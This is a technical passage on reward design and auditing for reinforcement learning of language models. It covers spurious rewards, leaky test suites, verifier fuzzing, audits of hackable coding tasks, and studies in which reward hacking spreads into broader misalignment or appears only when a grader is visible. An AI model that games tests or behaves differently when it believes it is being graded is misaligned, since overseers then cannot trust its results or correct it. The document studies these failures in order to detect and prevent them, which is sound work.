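Writing separate code for an evaluation helps because a mistake in one scorer can make the two results disagree, though the company would still have to find out which one is wrong. Separate evaluations can also contain mistakes, and two teams that use the same LLM judge may share its biases even if they write different code.

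### The case against the claim

A single general reward can also fail. Skalse and colleagues' theorem applies to any proxy, whether it consists of 147 functions or one neural network. They conclude that learned reward models are almost certainly hackable and recommend checking a policy trained on one before deploying it. *Correlated Proxies* says that proxy rewards for complex tasks are nearly always misspecified in practice.

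A team that replaces its answer checker and test runner with one reward model has fewer pieces of code to inspect, but it may measure both maths and programming less accurately. In the RLAR experiments, training Llama with a single reward model lowered its average benchmark score much more than training it with rewards assigned to tasks by hand did.

Modular rewards are also easier to repair. If the company finds that its refund criterion is wrong, it can change that criterion alone. Retraining a single reward model could also change the scores it gives on unrelated tasks. Zarov and colleagues corrected individual environments during their training run. With a single reward model, each correction could have changed the rewards across the whole run.

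Reusing a scorer gives engineers more chances to find its defects. A scorer used for 40 tasks grades more kinds of output than one used for a single task, and correcting it once benefits all 40 tasks. For example, in response to the repeat-grading fault in the Avalon run, Zarov and colleagues added a safeguard to the shared software, and 48 environments adopted it. If each environment had used its own grading system, someone would have had to find and correct the fault up to 48 times.

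A faulty specialised reward may also affect a smaller part of training. One bad environment among 147 might supply less than 1% of the rollouts, whereas a bias in a universal reward model can affect every rollout. Training on other tasks may discourage the habit the model learns in the bad environment. But a fault confined to one reward in the code can still affect the model more widely. In the GLM run, scores fell in other areas when two verifiers were weak.

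Replacing a faulty reward function stops it from reinforcing the wrong behaviour but does not undo the updates it has already caused. Heavy reuse of a scorer can also give false confidence, because its long record may come from tasks that all share an assumption that does not hold for a new task.

There is also a theoretical argument against specialised rewards. A reward for one narrow task leaves out almost everything else that people value, such as honesty or the safety of other systems. Skalse and colleagues argue that such a reward will be hackable if the true reward covers those broader values. A general preference model could penalise a harmful way of completing the task, but only if it judges those values accurately. Skalse and colleagues consider encoding broad human values in a reward difficult and perhaps intractable, and they suggest looking at alternatives to maximising a reward,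 including imitation and constrained reinforcement learning.

The Avalon audit cannot settle this disagreement because it has no comparison group. It shows that faults were common in one large collection of environments, but not that flexible rewards caused them. A direct test would involve training the same model on the same tasks, with separate rewards in one run and a general reward in another, then searching equally hard for faults in both. The test would also have to record the effort spent on each system, because a team with more time to audit will find more faults even if the rewards are no worse.

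Some of Avalon's faults would probably remain under a single reward. If the environment reveals the correct answer, the policy can copy it and satisfy a universal judge as easily as a specialised checker. A wrong reference answer would also cause scoring errors in any judge that relies on it. But a single reward would remove routing mistakes, because it needs no task labels, and would also remove the product of pass rates that rewarded random guessing in the cryptography environment.

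## What experiments that change only the reward have shown

A flexible reward system also makes controlled experiments easier. A team can run the same training twice, changing only the reward, and attribute differences between the two models to that change. The company could train one copy of its model with its current refund criterion and another with a stricter one, then count how often each copy promises refunds that the rules forbid.

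### What to hold fixed and what to compare with

Both runs have to start from the same model weights and use the same prompts in the same order, the same group size, sampling temperature and optimiser settings, and the same number of updates. If any of these differed between the runs, it could affect the results, and the team would wrongly attribute the effect to the reward.

Runs being compared should also use the same random seed, although this helps only at the start. The runs can begin with identical rollouts, but their weights differ after the first update, so later rollouts also differ, partly by chance. A team needs several pairs of runs, with a different seed for each pair, to learn how large a gap chance alone can produce.

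Two runs with the same number of training steps can use different amounts of compute. If a trainer replaces groups whose rollouts all score the same, a reward that produces more of these groups also makes the trainer generate more rollouts. A reward that favours long answers increases the compute needed for each rollout. Both copies of the model must also be evaluated in the same way. If the company scored each copy with the criterion used to train it, the copy with the laxer criterion could look better even if it behaved worse.

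Swapping one reward component for another can have a larger effect than a team intends if the new component has a wider range than the old one. The effect can also be smaller than intended if GRPO's normalisation cancels the change, as in the GDPO experiments with length weights. Changing two rewards at once makes their effects hard to separate, as with the two weak verifiers in the GLM-4.5V run.

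Comparing a model before and after training doesn't isolate the effect of the reward's information, because almost any training teaches a model where to put its answer and how long its response should be. To separate these effects, researchers can train another copy of the starting model in the same way but with a *control reward*, which lacks the information whose effect they want to measure, as a placebo lacks the drug.

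*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) uses three control rewards for maths. A random reward gives 1 with a probability of 0.5, whatever the answer. An inverted reward gives 1 to wrong answers and 0 to correct ones. The third gives 1 to answers that match a wrong label chosen by a vote among the model's own answers. In GRPO, inverting rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1 flips the sign of all four advantages, so if a model still improves under the inverted reward, the improvement can't come from rewarding correct answers.

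### Random rewards that raised maths scores

The best-known use of control rewards is by Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in maths, with GRPO and several different rewards, then tested it on MATH-500:

| What earned the reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
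| Chance | 21.4 |
| The required format | 13.8 |

Only about 7.7 of the 29.1 points gained with the correct-answer reward seem to depend on knowing the right answer, assuming that the effects simply add together. A team that hadn't also tested the random reward would have credited the correct-answer reward with the full gain. The reported figures also changed between versions of the paper. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, who reviewed several claims of this kind, quote an abstract that gives 16.4 points for the format reward.

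*Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up by the same team, reports that the gains do not generalise beyond Qwen models. OLMo 2 7B, for example, improved only when the reward was based on correct answers.

It is not obvious why a random reward should change a model in any consistent direction. Its advantages are positive as often as negative, so over many rollouts they should cancel out. The version of *Spurious Rewards* at ICML, a machine learning conference, traces the effect to the limit that GRPO places on the size of each step. For every token, the objective contains the term

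$$\min\big(qA,\ \text{clip}(q,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

where $q$ is the token's current probability divided by its probability at sampling time, $A$ is the advantage, and the clip function keeps $q$ between the two limits. Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.2. When the advantage is positive, the term stops rewarding an increase once $q$ passes 1.2. When it is negative, the term stops rewarding a decrease once $q$ falls below 0.8. Between the limits, random pushes up and down cancel on average. Above 1.2, only the downward pushes still act, and below 0.8, only the upward ones do.

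The limits are ratios, so they affect likely and unlikely tokens differently. A token with a probability of 0.9 at sampling time would have to reach an impossible 1.08 to pass the upper limit, so clipping can only push it up. A token that started at 0.02 passes the limit at 0.024, and the remaining negative advantages push it back down. As a result, the model's usual choices become more likely. This can happen only if the trainer makes more than one update from the same rollouts, because $q$ equals 1 at the first update.

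Qwen often reasons in code when solving maths problems. It did so in about 65% of answers before training and over 90% after training with spurious rewards, according to Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, a newsletter article by a co-author of the paper. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose along with this share. A random reward could therefore help Qwen by strengthening a habit that was already useful, while a model with a worse habit would gain nothing.

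*Reasoning or Memorization?* attributes the results to data contamination instead. If a model saw the benchmark's problems during pre-training, it can recall some answers, and training that makes its output less varied may make recall more reliable. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks for this recall inside the network and identifies layers that seem to switch the model from reasoning to memorised answers. It counts a question as leaked whenever the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. This assumes part of what the analysis is supposed to show, since better formatting or luck can also turn a wrong answer into a right one.

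The evidence on contamination is mixed. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) treats its training data as uncontaminated because the data does not appear among the listed sources of Qwen2.5-Math. That list may be incomplete, and the test set could have leaked even if the training problems did not. Like the clipping account, the paper finds little learning from the random reward itself. Updates mainly change the policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its choices are.

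These explanations can all be partly right. Clipping explains how an uninformative reward can move the weights in a consistent direction. Useful coding habits or memorised answers would explain why that movement raised this score on this model. Testing the model on problems written after its pre-training would help to separate coding habits from memorisation, because the model could still reason in code but could not have memorised the answers.

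Chandak and colleagues object to the baseline rather than the explanation, arguing that if reinforcement learning improves reasoning, it should at least beat better prompting. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* strengthens the objection by showing that a deliberately irrelevant prompt improved the Qwen model's MATH-500 result by 19.4% over the default prompt, without any training. To show that a new maths reward works, a team would therefore need to compare it with a random reward and a well-prompted starting model, and repeat the test on a second model family.

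### A leaky test suite and a stricter one

Unlike a random reward, which is obviously wrong, the rewards in the Avalon audit were mostly right, with errors in particular places. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) tested how such errors affect a coding model. Zhang preregistered the experiment, fixing the main measures and the threshold for a worrying result before running it.

The tasks came from MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises with about three tests each. A later project, MBPP+, added about 105 automatically generated tests per task. Some wrong programs pass the original tests but fail the added ones. These programs pass the original tests every time they appear, so the error does not average out over training as random noise would.

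Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 MBPP tasks for 400 steps, with groups of eight. One set of runs rewarded programs for passing the original tests, and the other for passing the added tests. Both sets used the same tasks, prompts and settings, and each had five runs with different seeds. Zhang then tested both sets of models on 128 other MBPP tasks and 164 tasks from a second benchmark, using only the stricter kind of tests.

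The models trained on the stricter tests finished 0.20 percentage points ahead, with a 90% interval from −0.42 to +0.74. Zhang had decided before the experiment that a loss smaller than 1.5 points would not matter, and the upper bound on the loss was 0.75 points. However, training itself raised scores by only 2.3 to 2.9 points on MBPP and 1.6 to 1.7 on the other benchmark, so a loss of 0.75 points would still be about a third of the gain from training.

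Runs with the leaky tests recorded 8.37 points more training reward than runs with the strict tests, but almost none of this difference appeared as better performance on new tasks. A team comparing only the reward curves would have wrongly chosen the leaky tests.

Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the added tests and estimated that about 48% were wrong (95% interval 36% to 61%). In the other cases, the added tests rejected acceptable code, used invalid inputs or ran out of time, or Zhang could not tell whether the program was wrong. The estimate started at 69% and fell as Zhang found more explanations for the failures other than wrong code. MBPP and MBPP+ have no tests in common on 313 of 378 tasks, so swapping them changed the number and kind of tests as well as the leaks. Evaluating with the stricter kind of tests should, if anything, have favoured the models trained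 on them, which makes the small gap more convincing.

Under GRPO, tests that pass some wrong programs can reward wrong code in two ways. Suppose a group contains one correct program, one wrong program that passes and two that fail. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, so both passing programs get an advantage of +1 and the update doesn't favor the correct one. If the group has no correct program, the wrong program that passes gets the only positive advantage. In 11.9% of groups with at least one passing program, all the passing programs were wrong according to the stricter tests.

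Even so, the policy did not learn to produce more programs that passed only because of a leak. These programs made up 14.5% of rewarded rollouts in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, and their share did not grow when training continued to 800 steps. The untrained models already made the same mistakes. Zhang sampled them on 11 persistent leaks and kept only the programs that passed the weak tests. For nine of the leaks, the typical wrong output was at least as common in these programs as it was after training.

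A probable reason is that these errors were nearly correct attempts to solve the exercise. On the leak that let through the most wrong programs, all 55 that Zhang confirmed as wrong were different. A wrong formula that happens to pass three tests on one exercise does not help with the next. A trick such as returning an object that compares as equal to everything would pass tests on many exercises, so training would reinforce it much more often.

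Two further models, from DeepSeek and Meta, also lost less than the 1.5-point margin on new tasks. All three models had between 1 and 1.5 billion parameters and worked on short exercises, so a larger model could still learn to seek out leaks in a longer run. There was also a hint of damage confined to tasks whose original tests were leaky. On those 47 test tasks, the first model did 1.6 points better after training on the strict tests, compared with 0.03 points on the other 81. But five tasks accounted for 60% of that gap, and the other two models did not clearly show the same pattern.

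Experiments with artificial errors suggest that the pattern of reward errors matters more than their rate. In two studies cited by Zhang, Plesner and colleagues flipped rewards at random and saw little loss in performance at error rates up to 15%, while Egashira and colleagues rewarded systematic errors in arithmetic and got results ranging from a lower plateau to collapse. A 10% error rate in the company's test runner could therefore do little harm or make training collapse, depending on whether the errors share a pattern that the policy can learn.

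### Effects on behaviour the reward never scored

The company's test runner scores only code, but each update also changes the weights the model uses in support chats. Experiments on how training for one task affects behaviour in others grew out of work on *emergent misalignment*, where training a model on one narrow bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general. The original finding came in 2025, when Owain Evans and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code and it began advising bored users to take expired medicines, according to the blog Astral Codex Ten.

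That training involved no hacked reward. But in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, found that models which learned to hack rewards in environments from Anthropic's own training became misaligned more broadly. Hu, Ward and colleagues write in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (2026) that reward hacking might spread to behaviours such as deception and research sabotage.

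Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, studied emergent misalignment from reward hacking at the UK AI Security Institute, using environments outside Anthropic's production training. They also tried inoculation prompting, which usually means telling the model during training that the bad behaviour is acceptable there. A reply below their post concedes that low rates of misalignment and fairly wide error bars make those experiments hard to interpret. The finding seems to have carried over only partly so far.

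Qi and colleagues at Anthropic got a narrower result in August 2026. According to Astral Codex Ten, they trained a version of Claude Opus on the worst environments they could find, many of them faulty or impossible to solve honestly, and compared it with the regular model. The new model cheated on many benchmarks and also hacked in a replica of the conditions in which OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's website. But on alignment tests without hacking, benchmarks or grading, it did no worse than regular Opus. It refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet. It did these things only when the researchers told it that it would be graded and placed a visible grader in its environment.

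This experiment compared environments more than rewards, because faulty environments also have their own prompts and tasks, including impossible ones. An experiment that changed only the reward would train a second copy of the model on the same tasks with the scoring repaired, where repair is possible.

One study found broad spread and the other found it mainly in graded settings, which may depend partly on what the model takes its own behaviour to mean. In the work by Evans and colleagues, a model could write insecure code without becoming generally worse if the user needed the code for a cybersecurity class. The code was just as insecure, but writing it no longer implied bad intentions. Astral Codex Ten suggests that the Claude model may similarly have treated hacking a grader as part of passing its training, not as evidence about its character. Zhang makes a similar argument that the wrong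 programs in the leaky tests did not look like cheating, so they lacked the meaning through which reward hacking led to misalignment in the study by MacDiarmid and colleagues.

The same blog describes a theory by the pseudonymous writer Nostalgebraist that distinguishes reflexes from goal-seeking. A reflex, such as opening an answer with a teasing sentence, involves no reasoning about consequences and should appear everywhere. Hacking takes planning and raises the reward only where there is something to hack, which would explain why a visible grader brought the behaviour back. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, instead divides the cases by type of reward. In his view, a policy can hack an automatic check but can only flatter or otherwise sway a rubric judge, and it may treat people as it treats those judges. The company's support rubric could therefore be the likelier source of bad habits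 in conversation, even though its test runner is easier to cheat.

None of these explanations has been decisively tested, and the two Anthropic studies probably differed in their models and other training as well as their environments. A better test would use one model and one hackable environment, vary only what the prompt says about exploiting the grader, and measure behaviour both with and without a visible grader. Even if the behaviour spreads only narrowly, it could still cause harm, because an agent working on a company's software often sees tests and automated reviews and could easily mistake its real work for a graded task.

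### A reward for one personality

Habits of style can spread, just as cheating can. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* explains why ChatGPT began to mention goblins and gremlins unusually often. A reward for its optional "Nerdy" personality favoured answers that mentioned these creatures. According to OpenAI figures reported in Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy*, responses with this personality made up 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7% of the goblin mentions, a rate per response about 78 times that of other responses. OpenAI also compared answers to the same problem with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, the reward tended to score the answers with those words higher.

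OpenAI applied the reward only to the Nerdy personality, yet the habit also appeared elsewhere. It could have spread because training the personality changed weights that every other conversation used, and some of the model's outputs may also have become examples for later training. If they did, replacing the reward may not fix the fault, because later models can still learn it from those examples. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did. When OpenAI searched the example answers used to fine-tune GPT-5.5, it found many goblins and gremlins, along with an excess of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

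OpenAI retired the personality, removed the reward and filtered the training data. Retiring the personality lowered the count in GPT-5.4, but this sequence of repairs is not a controlled experiment. Telling how much of the habit came through the weights and how much through the examples would require a separate run on the same data without the reward. A change in behaviour also doesn't prove that a habit is gone from the weights. Zhang cites an experiment by Beigi and colleagues in which a correct reward reduced hacking to 3%, but the model kept the ability to hack.

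Training good behavior in one subject can also improve behavior in others. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models* describes a study in which OpenAI added a small share of conversations that rewarded traits such as honesty and openness to correction. The model improved on 44 of 53 independent benchmarks. Training on health conversations alone also improved results on reward hacking and deception, and training without health or science data improved results on health. The added conversations changed the prompts as well as the rewards, so the study doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the rewards.

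### Tracing a trait to a reward

In each of these experiments, researchers chose a reward and looked for its effects. Developers more often find an unwelcome trait in a finished model and then look for its cause. Anthropic searched the training of Claude Mythos 5 for the cause of biased reasoning that the model had shown during a cybersecurity incident, but could not identify a single root cause.

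If a team relied on reward swaps alone, testing each of Avalon's 147 environments by leaving it out of training would take 735 additional runs at five seeds each, and would still miss traits that two environments produce together. Researchers therefore want to measure the pressure on a trait within a single run.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026), written with co-authors at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduced a framework called Trait Selection Decomposition (TSD). It quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning, so that researchers can compare explanations they have so far mostly debated in words. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems, wants to use such measurements to find the causes of misaligned traits and act on those instead of the symptoms.

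Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, work out a related calculation in full. They give each pair of prompt and response a score $s$ for some trait, such as agreeing with the user, and write $T$ for the average score. For a fixed way of scoring responses, the change in $T$ over one update is

$$\Delta T = \text{Cov}(\omega, s)$$

where $\omega$ is the response's probability after the update divided by its probability before. Suppose 25% of answers follow a user's hint, and an update multiplies the probability of each of those answers by 1.2. The share then rises to 30%, and the covariance is 0.05. Biologists know this as the selection part of the Price equation, which describes how the average of a trait changes between generations. A second term covers cases where the score of the same response changes, as it can when researchers measure the trait from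 the network's internal activity.

A trait can become more common without earning any reward if it tends to occur in responses that earn reward for something else. Soubki and colleagues call this *hitchhiking*. They first trained a simple policy with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each, and gave some actions a trait that the reward ignored. The trait spread when it was more common among good actions and declined when it was more common among bad ones.

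They then trained a small Qwen model on multiple-choice arithmetic questions that included a hint from the user, and rewarded only correct answers. In different runs, the hint was right between 10% and 90% of the time. Models trained with hints that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint in the test. The code that computed the reward was identical in every run, so the habit came from how often agreeing with the user was correct in the training prompts. The results of swapping rewards to find a cause can therefore depend on the dataset, since the same answer checker can be safe on one dataset and teach a model to defer to users on another.

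The equation follows from the definitions, so it holds whatever caused the update. When Soubki and colleagues' estimates match the measured change in a trait, this confirms that they can estimate the covariance from samples, but it doesn't confirm any theory of why the trait changed. The calculation also needs the model's probabilities from before and after the update, so it can only account for a change that has already happened.

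With several rewards, similar arithmetic could indicate which of them is responsible. Suppose that an update changed each response's probability in proportion to its advantage, and that the advantage were a weighted sum of separately normalised rewards, as in GDPO before the batch step. Then

$$\text{Cov}(\omega, s) = \eta \sum_k w_k\, \text{Cov}(A_k, s)$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the step, and $w_k$ and $A_k$ are the weight and advantage of reward $k$. Take four support replies, of which the first two contain an apology. If the first and last are accurate, the advantages for accuracy are +1, −1, −1 and +1, and their covariance with apologising is zero. If the first two also have the better tone, the advantages for tone are +1, +1, −1 and −1, and the covariance is 0.5. All the pressure towards apologies then comes from the tone reward.

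In real training, updates on code can also change the probability of an apology in a support chat, and the advantages in the support data would not explain that change. Two rewards can also favor the same replies. If the accurate replies had also had the better tone, both covariances would be 0.5, and the company could not tell from them which reward to change. It would have to train one copy of the model without the tone reward and another without the accuracy reward, then count the apologies from each.

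## Testing and auditing rewards before and during training

A team that often changes its rewards has to test them before training, at every change, and while the policy is learning to maximise them. Researchers have published experiments on most of the methods used before and during training, but the routine for changing a reward relies more on engineering judgement.

### Scoring policies that do nothing useful

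The easiest test is to score policies that can't do the task, such as ones that always give the same answer, return an empty response or answer at random. Each should earn about zero. For the Avalon environments, Zarov and colleagues wrote automated tests that check this for programs that always pass, always fail, return nothing or give a constant answer. A team can rerun such tests whenever someone edits the reward code.

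Useless policies often score well when most test cases have the same answer, as in Avalon's graphics environment, where 93% of the visible cases for one function expected a failure. Youden's J corrects for this by adding a program's accuracy on cases that should succeed (the true-positive rate) to its accuracy on cases that should fail (the true-negative rate) and subtracting 1. With 7% of cases in the first group and 93% in the second, four programs would score as follows:

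| Program | Accuracy on cases that should succeed | Accuracy on cases that should fail | Raw accuracy | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always reports failure | 0% | 100% | 0.93 | 0 |
| Answers at random | 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 0 |
| Partly works | 60% | 90% | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Works perfectly | 100% | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

If the reward were raw accuracy, GRPO would reinforce the program that always reports failure over the one that partly works. J reverses that order, but it also gives each of the rarer cases much more weight. Among 100 cases, one of the 7 that should succeed changes J by 0.14, about 13 times as much as one of the other 93. A single faulty test among those 7 can therefore distort the reward, so adding more cases that should succeed helps.

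For tasks with more than two possible answers, Zarov and colleagues gave equal credit to each class of answer. For tasks that involve predicting a number, they set zero at the score of a trivial baseline. In some of these tasks, zero had originally been below that baseline, so a program that always predicted the average scored well.

The same test works on rubrics. Suppose the company's support model answers every customer with "I'm sorry to hear that. Could you tell me more?" The reply is polite and contains nothing false about refunds, so a lenient judge might give it 0.5 for accuracy and 0.2 for tone. Its total of 0.7 is higher than the 0.65 for an accurate but rude reply that half solves the problem. Giving credit for accuracy only when a reply answers the question would reduce the polite reply's total to 0.2.

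For GRPO, the most important check is whether a trivial, useless answer scores higher than the policy's current genuine attempts. A team can test this by scoring such answers alongside a few hundred rollouts from the starting model.

### Fuzzing the verifier

Testing with trivial policies can't reveal whether a verifier accepts plausible but wrong attempts. *Fuzzing*, a technique from software testing, searches for such errors by feeding a program many awkward inputs. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) fuzzes verifiers for maths answers, short programs and JSON tool calls.

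The process starts with tasks that have known answers. A script generates completions with specific defects or unusual formats, such as a second, contradictory answer or an unexpected field, and labels each one correct or incorrect. The current verifier and a stricter one then score every completion. Engineers inspect the completions that only the current verifier accepts, add a check, and repeat with new variations.

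Ray deliberately built faults into the verifiers, so their false-positive rates (the share of wrong completions they accepted) of 56% to 87% say little about verifiers in actual use. It is more useful to see how much each added check helped:

| Verifier | Wrong completions accepted as Ray added checks |
|---|---|
| Maths | 100 of 120 at first; 28 after requiring a marked final answer; 28 after rejecting contradictory answers; 0 after tightening the numerical comparison |
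| Tool calls | 437 of 500 at first; 374 after checking the tool's name; 187 after checking argument values; 124 after rejecting extra fields; 62 after rejecting duplicate fields; 0 after requiring an exact JSON object |
| Code | 55 of 100 at first; 26 after checking returned values instead of printed text; 0 after adding hidden tests |

Ray also tested existing open-source tools. Out of 60 wrong maths answers, the checker math-verify accepted 10, all of which mentioned the right number without marking it as the final answer. A stricter checker built on SymPy, a library for symbolic maths, accepted none of the 60. Both checkers accepted all 40 correct answers. Ray sees a drawback in the stricter checker because it accepted 40 of the 100 completions instead of 50 and could parse fewer of them, but the 10 extra completions it rejected were all wrong. It would wrongly reject correct answers in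 formats it can't read.

A third tool, jsonschema, accepted none of 80 faulty tool calls, but only because it could not parse any of them. To catch this, a team should report how many completions the verifier could parse, how many correct ones it rejected, and how many wrong ones it accepted.

Ray trained two simple algorithms, rather than a language model, to choose among fixed answer templates using only the reward. With the faulty maths verifier, both reached an average reward of about 0.97, but only 15% to 17% of their answers passed the stricter verifier. In 94 of 100 trials, random search took at most two tries to find a wrong answer that earned the reward. The pool contained many such answers, so this result doesn't show how quickly a language model would find one.

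### Measuring how many tasks accept wrong solutions

Fuzzing relies on an engineer to think of the kinds of error to test. For coding tasks, a team can also have a language model attack the tests, as in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026). The audit covered 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source Python projects. Each task comes with tests and a reference fix.

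The attacker proposed up to three code changes meant to pass the tests without fixing the bug. Rajan ran the more promising ones. For each change that passed, a script called the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs and recorded any difference in behaviour from the reference fix. A task counted as hackable if a change passed its tests but behaved differently from the reference fix.

| Attacker | Hackable tasks | Hackable on an input the bug report describes |
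|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, without seeing the reference fix | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The rate depends as much on the attacker as on the tests, so an audit result means little unless the team names the attacker and repeats the run. The last column is the safer figure because a change that differs from the reference may still be a valid alternative. Running the code also matters. When Sonnet 5.5 had not seen the reference fix, 31% of its passing "exploits" were that fix, and an audit that counted every pass would have reported them as faults.

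Comparing the audit with a public leaderboard may take less work than other ways of validating it, but it provides only weak evidence. Models should pass a task more often if its tests accept wrong solutions. Across 134 submissions, average pass rates on the 28 tasks that Sonnet 5.5, the attacker, hacked in its first run were 28.6 percentage points higher than on other tasks of similar difficulty. But the gap was almost as large, at 27.1 points, when Rajan selected every task the attacker had passed, whether or not it had cheated. Some tasks have tests that almost no model passes, and these lower the average for the tasks the attacker failed. The tasks it passed therefore look easier even if their tests are sound.

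Among tasks that the attacker could pass, random selections matched the first gap 9% of the time. Combining three attacker runs gave a modest effect that was less likely to be due to chance (p = 0.014). An earlier list of 14 flagged tasks, including three false alarms, also seemed consistent with the leaderboard, since 123 of the 134 submissions passed the flagged tasks more often than the others. However, all the submissions attempted the same 49 tasks, so one unusual task can shift nearly all their results at once. A leaderboard correlation alone therefore can't validate an audit.

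A grader can be too tolerant even when an attacker finds no shortcut. To test for this, Rajan corrupted correct outputs for 40 scientific tasks by adding noise, rescaling values or shuffling rows. The graders for five tasks accepted clearly wrong outputs. A separate language model agent, which had an hour per task to find a shortcut, scored zero on all 61 tasks it finished, including four of those five.

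Repairs to tests need the same scrutiny as the original tests. Rajan had a language model write new tests to block the wrong solutions. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 failed on the reference fix, so they would have rejected correct work. An LLM judge then assessed whether each test blocked the wrong solution it targeted. Among the verdicts that Rajan could check by running the code, 30 of the 61 positive ones were wrong. In the run that didn't filter out tests that failed on the reference fix, the judge reported that seven of eight hackable tasks were repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one.

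### Changing a reward

When the company edits its refund criterion or adds a new component, it should record a new version, score saved rollouts under the old and new versions, compare the rankings, and test the trained model with a separate evaluation. Parts of this routine resemble published methods, but the whole is engineering judgement.

A reward's version should cover everything that can change a score, including the code, weights, thresholds, test files, judge model and judge prompt. The trainer should store the version with every rollout. Ray's logs include the verifier's version with each decision. An accident in Rajan's audit shows why this is needed. The repair program looked up incorrect solutions by their position in a results file that a later run had replaced, so 19 of the 20 solutions it targeted were not the ones Rajan had verified, and no error message appeared.

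Replaying saved rollouts extends Ray's comparison of two verifiers on the same completions. Average scores are not enough, because GRPO learns from differences within a group. Suppose a stricter refund criterion changes the scores of four support replies like this:

| Reply | Old reward | Old advantage | New reward | New advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.85 | +1.27 | 0.35 | −0.82 |
| B | 0.65 | +0.25 | 0.65 | +1.15 |
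| C | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.60 | +0.82 |
| D | 0.30 | −1.52 | 0.30 | −1.15 |

The average reward falls only from 0.60 to 0.475, but reply A, previously the best, now has a negative advantage. Two of the six pairs have changed order, A with B and A with C. Someone should read reply A to find out whether it contains a false promise or the new criterion was misapplied to a true statement. If the reward uses an LLM judge, the company should also score the rollouts twice under the old version, because some pairs will change order through noise alone.

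The saved set should include known hacks, correct but unusual solutions, and ordinary rollouts. For tasks with tools, the company also has to save the final state of files and databases so that the new reward can check it.

Replay can miss loopholes that a new reward opens, because the saved rollouts come from policies trained on earlier rewards. A short trial run with the new reward would produce fresh rollouts to inspect. All rollouts in a group should also use the same reward version so that their scores stay comparable.

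The separate evaluation needs its own scoring code, and its tasks must be ones that the team does not use to adjust the reward. Zhang's experiment with leaky coding tests is direct evidence for this step, because the training reward alone would have favoured the leaky tests. The evaluation should also include some tasks with known loopholes left open, because a model can behave well on repaired tasks and still cheat elsewhere.

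### Watching a training run

The total reward can rise while the property that matters most gets worse. Suppose the average support reply initially scores 0.8 for accuracy, 0.5 for solving the problem and 0.5 for tone, for a weighted total of 0.65. If accuracy falls to 0.7 and tone rises to 1, the total rises to 0.70. Plotting each component separately would reveal the drop in accuracy.

Even complete logs of the reward can't reveal every error. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove this for a verifier that accepts all correct responses and some wrong ones. Both kinds earn a reward of 1, so training proceeds exactly as it would if every accepted response were correct. A monitor that knows only the prompts, responses, rewards and gradients can't tell the two situations apart. The proof doesn't cover monitors with more knowledge of the task, such as an engineer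 who reads an accepted program and may well see that it is wrong.

Zarov and colleagues brought in this kind of knowledge by auditing the Avalon run every one to three days. Each round covered between 10,000 and 100,000 sessions. They extracted every tool result, reward, error and reason for stopping, then made four kinds of check:

- They looked for events that should never happen in any environment, such as two final results in one session or a reward that is not a finite number.
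- They measured how many sessions each environment lost to crashes and infrastructure errors.
- They searched tool calls and outputs for signs that the policy had reached the answer or the grader, including downloads from sites that host code.
- They looked for many sessions with exactly the same score, which usually means that a constant answer earns it. They also rebuilt the work from each environment's three best sessions to see what it actually did.

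They confirmed every finding in the raw logs before changing anything. They call the policy "the most thorough auditor" because rollouts exposed faults that code review had missed. Inspecting the best sessions is useful because GRPO reinforces whatever behavior they contain. A team with less computing power could run the same checks on fewer sessions but would miss more rare faults.

### Auditing rollouts with a stronger verifier

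Teams often have a strong check, such as a full test suite or a human review, that is too slow or expensive to run on every rollout. They can run a weaker verifier on every rollout and the strong check on some of those that pass. When the strong check catches a hack, the simplest response is to lower its reward. Moya and colleagues instead change the update, using a method called *projected audit correction*.

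Let $g$ be the gradient that raises the probability of passing the cheap verifier, and $h$ the gradient that raises the probability of the hacks found by audits. Subtracting $h$ from the update would discourage the hacks but might also discourage correct answers. The method first removes the part of $h$ that points along $g$:

$$\text{update} = g - \lambda\left(h - \frac{g \cdot h}{\|g\|^2}\, g\right)$$

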